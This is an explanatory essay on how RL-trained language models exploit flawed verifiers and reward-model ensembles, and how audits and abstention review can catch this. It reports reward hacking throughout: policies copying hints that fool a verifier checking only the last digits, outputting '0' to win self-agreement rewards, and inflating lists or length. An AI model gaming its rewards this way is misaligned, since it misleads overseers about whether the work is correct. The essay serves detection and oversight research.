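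Errors with a trigger are much more harmful than errors scattered at random. On a set of arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with a correct verifier reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also approved wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. Selective risk counts both kinds of error equally. In the four-band example, the ten errors about apologies could therefore do more damage than the other 36, if those are random.

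### Why reward models agree on wrong verdicts

An ensemble that abstains when its members disagree would catch the apologies only if some members scored them correctly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement as "blind to an error shared by all judges". Suppose each model's score is the true value plus an error b shared by all the models and an error eₖ of its own. The standard deviation of the scores then depends only on the eₖ, because the true value and b are the same for every model.

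Averaging more reward models doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the gap takes about four times as many models. But developers often fine-tune all the models from the same base, which can give them the same biases.

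*Helping or Herding?* found shared errors in ensembles whose five members were pretrained separately. In one dataset, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

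The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the summarisation experiments, the reward models did agree less about the policy's outputs as training went on. An ensemble that abstains on disagreement might therefore have abstained more often while still rewarding the excess length, so more abstention doesn't show that the ensemble is catching the errors that matter.

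Those reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, but newer judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine LLM judges on about 1,000 items and estimated that they carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A system that accepted only unanimous verdicts could therefore have been wrong on up to 51 of 341 items, or 15%.

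Training against several judges can also fail the way training against one does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics problems eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even when the solution was wrong.

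Agreement among the policy's own answers is an even weaker sign of correctness, because training can produce it directly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a policy rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. In two published examples, the policy worked out the right answers to a chemistry problem and a physics problem, then gave "0" as the final answer to both. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward. A system that abstained when answers disagreed would have accepted them all.

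### What training records cannot reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse how accepted errors grow during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it approves and 0 to the rest, and it never abstains. They assume that it approves every correct response, so its only errors are approvals of wrong ones.

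Let p be the share of responses that the verifier approves, and q the share of approved responses that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training raises p, and q can rise with it. Correctness falls when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

When 70% of answers are approved (p = 0.7) and 6.6% of those are wrong (q = 0.066), approving one more percentage point of answers adds 0.93 points to the share that are both approved and correct, as long as q stays the same. That share falls if q rises by more than about 1.3 points for each extra point of approval.

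A second formula gives the growth of q itself:

rate of change of ln(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [(w − v) · (v − n) + q × |w − v|²]

Here v, w and n are the directions of change in the policy's weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly approved and rejected responses, respectively. The first term in the brackets is positive when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones favours wrongly approved responses even more. This could happen if correct responses tend to be longer than rejected ones and wrongly approved responses are longer still. The last term is never negative and grows with q, so wrongly approved responses can speed up their own growth.

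The simplest case is a prompt with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each response. If the wrongly approved response is already more common, it becomes even more common relative to the correct one, although both earn the same reward. In simulations where the verifier initially approved two thirds of responses, correctness improved throughout the recorded period when 10% of the approved responses were wrong. When 30% were wrong, correctness improved and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the start. The exact percentages depend on the simulation, but the results show why wrongly approved responses are easier to control before they become common.

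Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee spotting the problem from the training records, even if they include every response, reward and update. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, starting policy and random choices. In one world, every approved response is correct, while in the other, some are wrong. The policy writes the same first response in both worlds, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. The same is true at every later step, so the two records are identical. A method that uses only these records must therefore report a problem in both worlds or in neither.

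We can know that some approved responses are wrong without knowing which ones. A third world could have the same records as the second, but with every correct approved response wrong and every wrong one correct. A guess about any particular approved response would then be right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no change to training that relies only on the records, such as a stronger KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

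These results rule out a guarantee, but a method may still work on a particular task. For example, a developer who knows that an apology doesn't answer a factual question can search the responses for apologies, using information that the rewards lack.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 112212 becomes 212112122112. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also included a hint that began incorrectly but ended with the correct two digits, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

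The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of examples, some of which copied the hint. After this training, the verifier approved 69.5% of the model's responses to test prompts, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier approved 99.4%, and 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how quickly training can amplify an exploit, but not how often a policy would find one by itself, because this model had already learned to copy the hint.

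They then repeated the training with audits, which revealed whether an approved response was correct. Each round had five steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of two prompts. The verifier checks them, and GRPO computes its usual update.
2. The system audits each approved response with a fixed probability.
3. From the errors it finds, the algorithm estimates h, the direction in which wrongly approved responses become more likely. If it audits a quarter of approved responses, each error counts four times.
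4. The algorithm removes the part of h that would change the overall approval rate. If g is the direction that raises approval fastest, what remains is h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) × g.
5. It scales the result to the size of the usual update, or to a fixed minimum if that update is very small, and subtracts it from the update.

Step 4 does not change how fast the approval rate grows, at least for small updates, so any reduction in wrongly approved responses must come with an equal increase in correctly approved ones. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

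| Training | Approved responses audited | Correct | Approved but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audit correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with audit correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with audit correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The result with full audits is not surprising, because a developer who knows whether every approved response is correct could use those labels as the reward. The result with a quarter of the audits is more useful, since it took 72 audits per run instead of 293. The labels also seem to matter more than the projection in step 4. Without the projection, the policy improved more slowly but ended at 98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of them.

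The mathematical guarantee requires exact gradients, a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and audits that are always right. The audits must also cover every wrongly approved response that the policy writes, and the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward. Random audits relax the coverage requirement, because the estimate of h is right on average as long as every approved response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. But the estimate becomes noisy when that chance is small. At 1%, each error that an audit finds would count 100 times, and most batches of 16 responses would contain no audit.

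Human audits would also have to finish before each update, which is rarely practical, and some exploits may need many checks. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced a flawed verifier with a fully reliable one at regular intervals. They had to use the reliable verifier at every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Most developers could therefore more realistically use audits to detect accepted errors and retrain the reward model than to correct every update.

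### When people label only the abstentions

Reviewers label the responses that a reward model abstains on, which gives developers information that the verifier in the proof does not. Moya and colleagues don't analyse this case, but each premise of their argument can be checked against it.

The proof requires two possible worlds that produce the same records. Those records now include the reviewers' labels and the original training data, so all of these labels must be the same in both worlds. The worlds can still differ on new responses that the reward model accepts and nobody audits, so this premise holds.

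The rest of training must also depend only on the records. But a retrained reward model may abstain on responses it used to accept. Reviewers would then label some of those responses, and the records from the two worlds could differ. The argument therefore covers only errors on responses that every version of the reward model accepts.

The part of the proof about detection requires only that the reward be the same in both worlds. This is true of a reward model's scores as well as of rewards that are exactly 0 or 1. The argument also holds when preferences are noisy, if a wrong verdict means one that most people would disagree with.

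The premise most open to dispute is that both worlds are plausible. The proof allows accepted responses to be right or wrong regardless of how reviewers judged similar ones, but human judgments are more regular than that. For example, a reward model's bias towards apologies might sometimes cancel out another fault in a response. The model would then abstain because the comparison looks close, and reviewers would choose the better response, which has no apology. Retraining on their choices could weaken the bias everywhere. *RLTHF* offers some support for such generalisation, since a small share of human labels made its reward model much more accurate on new comparisons.

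This is a good reason to expect labels on withheld cases to help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Reviewers never see the apologetic responses that the reward model scores confidently, so their labels can correct the flaw only if the network generalizes from other responses. The developer can't check whether it did by reviewing more withheld cases, because the errors are among the responses the model scores confidently.

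### A judge that stayed calibrated

Training doesn't always make a judge less reliable. The strongest evidence is the frozen LLM judge from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which stayed calibrated on the policy's own changing answers. The judge had 26 billion parameters and the policy 1.7 billion. For each answer to a mathematics problem, the judge estimated the probability P that the final answer was correct. The researchers showed it the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, averaged the results, and adjusted the average:

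reward = σ(1.04 × ln(P / (1 − P)) − 0.56)

A probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of about 0.71. The researchers chose the two constants using 1,024 labelled answers. Over 100 updates, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using an answer key and 72.8% using random rewards.

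This result is compatible with the proof by Moya and colleagues. The researchers knew that the judge had stayed calibrated because they checked every training answer against an answer key that played no part in the reward. They could not have told from the judge's probabilities alone that it was still reliable.

When the policy trained only on problems it usually failed, the judge did worse. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. With a cut-off of 50%, it approved 65% of correct answers and 9–10% of wrong ones. Since 83% of the answers were wrong, about two in five of those it approved must have been wrong. The judge didn't approve a larger share of the wrong answers as training went on, so the cause was probably the harder problems and not the policy learning to exploit the judge.

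A stricter threshold would not work equally well in every subject. In a test on fixed answers, when the judge's unadjusted probability was above 0.9, the judge was correct on 87% of the mathematics answers but only 74% of the code answers. A judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss a rare input on which the program fails.

The training evidence comes from one run per reward, on one small policy and one subject, and the researchers' own company built the judge. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, which gave the policy little to learn from and may have limited the pressure to exploit the judge. The experiment shows that calibration can survive training, but a developer with a different judge would still have to check whether it does.

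### Dividing review between abstentions and audits

Developers should divide human review between cases where the reward model abstains and a random sample of the verdicts it gives. Reviewing abstentions usually corrects more errors per hour, while auditing verdicts measures errors that would otherwise stay hidden. An audit's precision depends on how many verdicts people check and hardly at all on how many the model gave, so developers can audit a fixed number at each stage of training and use the rest of the review time for abstentions.

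The binomial bound used to set thresholds also applies to audits. If 300 random audits find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts is about 1%, and if they find 20, it is about 9.5%. At three minutes each, 300 audits take 15 hours. The bound applies only to the period the sample came from, so developers need a new sample as the policy changes.

Fewer audits are enough to detect a large change. Suppose the developer in the four-band example audits 100 accepted verdicts and investigates if at least 12 are wrong. This would trigger an investigation about 3% of the time at the original error rate of 6.6%, and about 97% of the time at the later rate of 19%. The flaw is harder to find before training amplifies it. Only ten of the 700 accepted comparisons involve apologies at first, so 100 audits have a 24% chance of including none of them.

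Developers can also audit some verdicts more often than others, if they weight the results to correct for selection bias. High-scoring responses are worth auditing more often because training makes them more common.

Auditors can also share the reward model's errors. If the reward model learned from hurried labellers to prefer long answers, equally hurried auditors may approve the same answers. Some audits should therefore go to people with more time, specialist knowledge or the means to check facts and run code.

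A sample of the policy's latest responses, both withheld and accepted, also lets developers recalibrate the threshold. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. A small sample can be enough. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 100 new labels reduced the judge's average calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But recalibration can't separate errors from correct verdicts that have the same confidence. If the reward model is most confident in its errors about apologies, a higher threshold will remove many correct verdicts before those errors, so the developer will have to retrain the model instead.

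Changes in the abstention rate are hard to interpret without audits. A fall may mean that retraining has improved the reward model, or that the policy has moved toward responses the reward model scores too highly. If audits find the same error rate as before, the system is as reliable as it was and needs less human review. If they find a higher error rate, the policy may be exploiting the reward model, and developers should pause training to investigate.

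Simple statistics about the responses can show where to look for errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, the share of responses containing lists rose from 8% to about half, and this was visible without new human labels. But a change in style is not always a fault. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average answer grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens, but it grew by almost the same amount when the reward came from the answer key. A sudden change in length or format is therefore a reason to audit more of the affected responses before deciding whether to penalise them.
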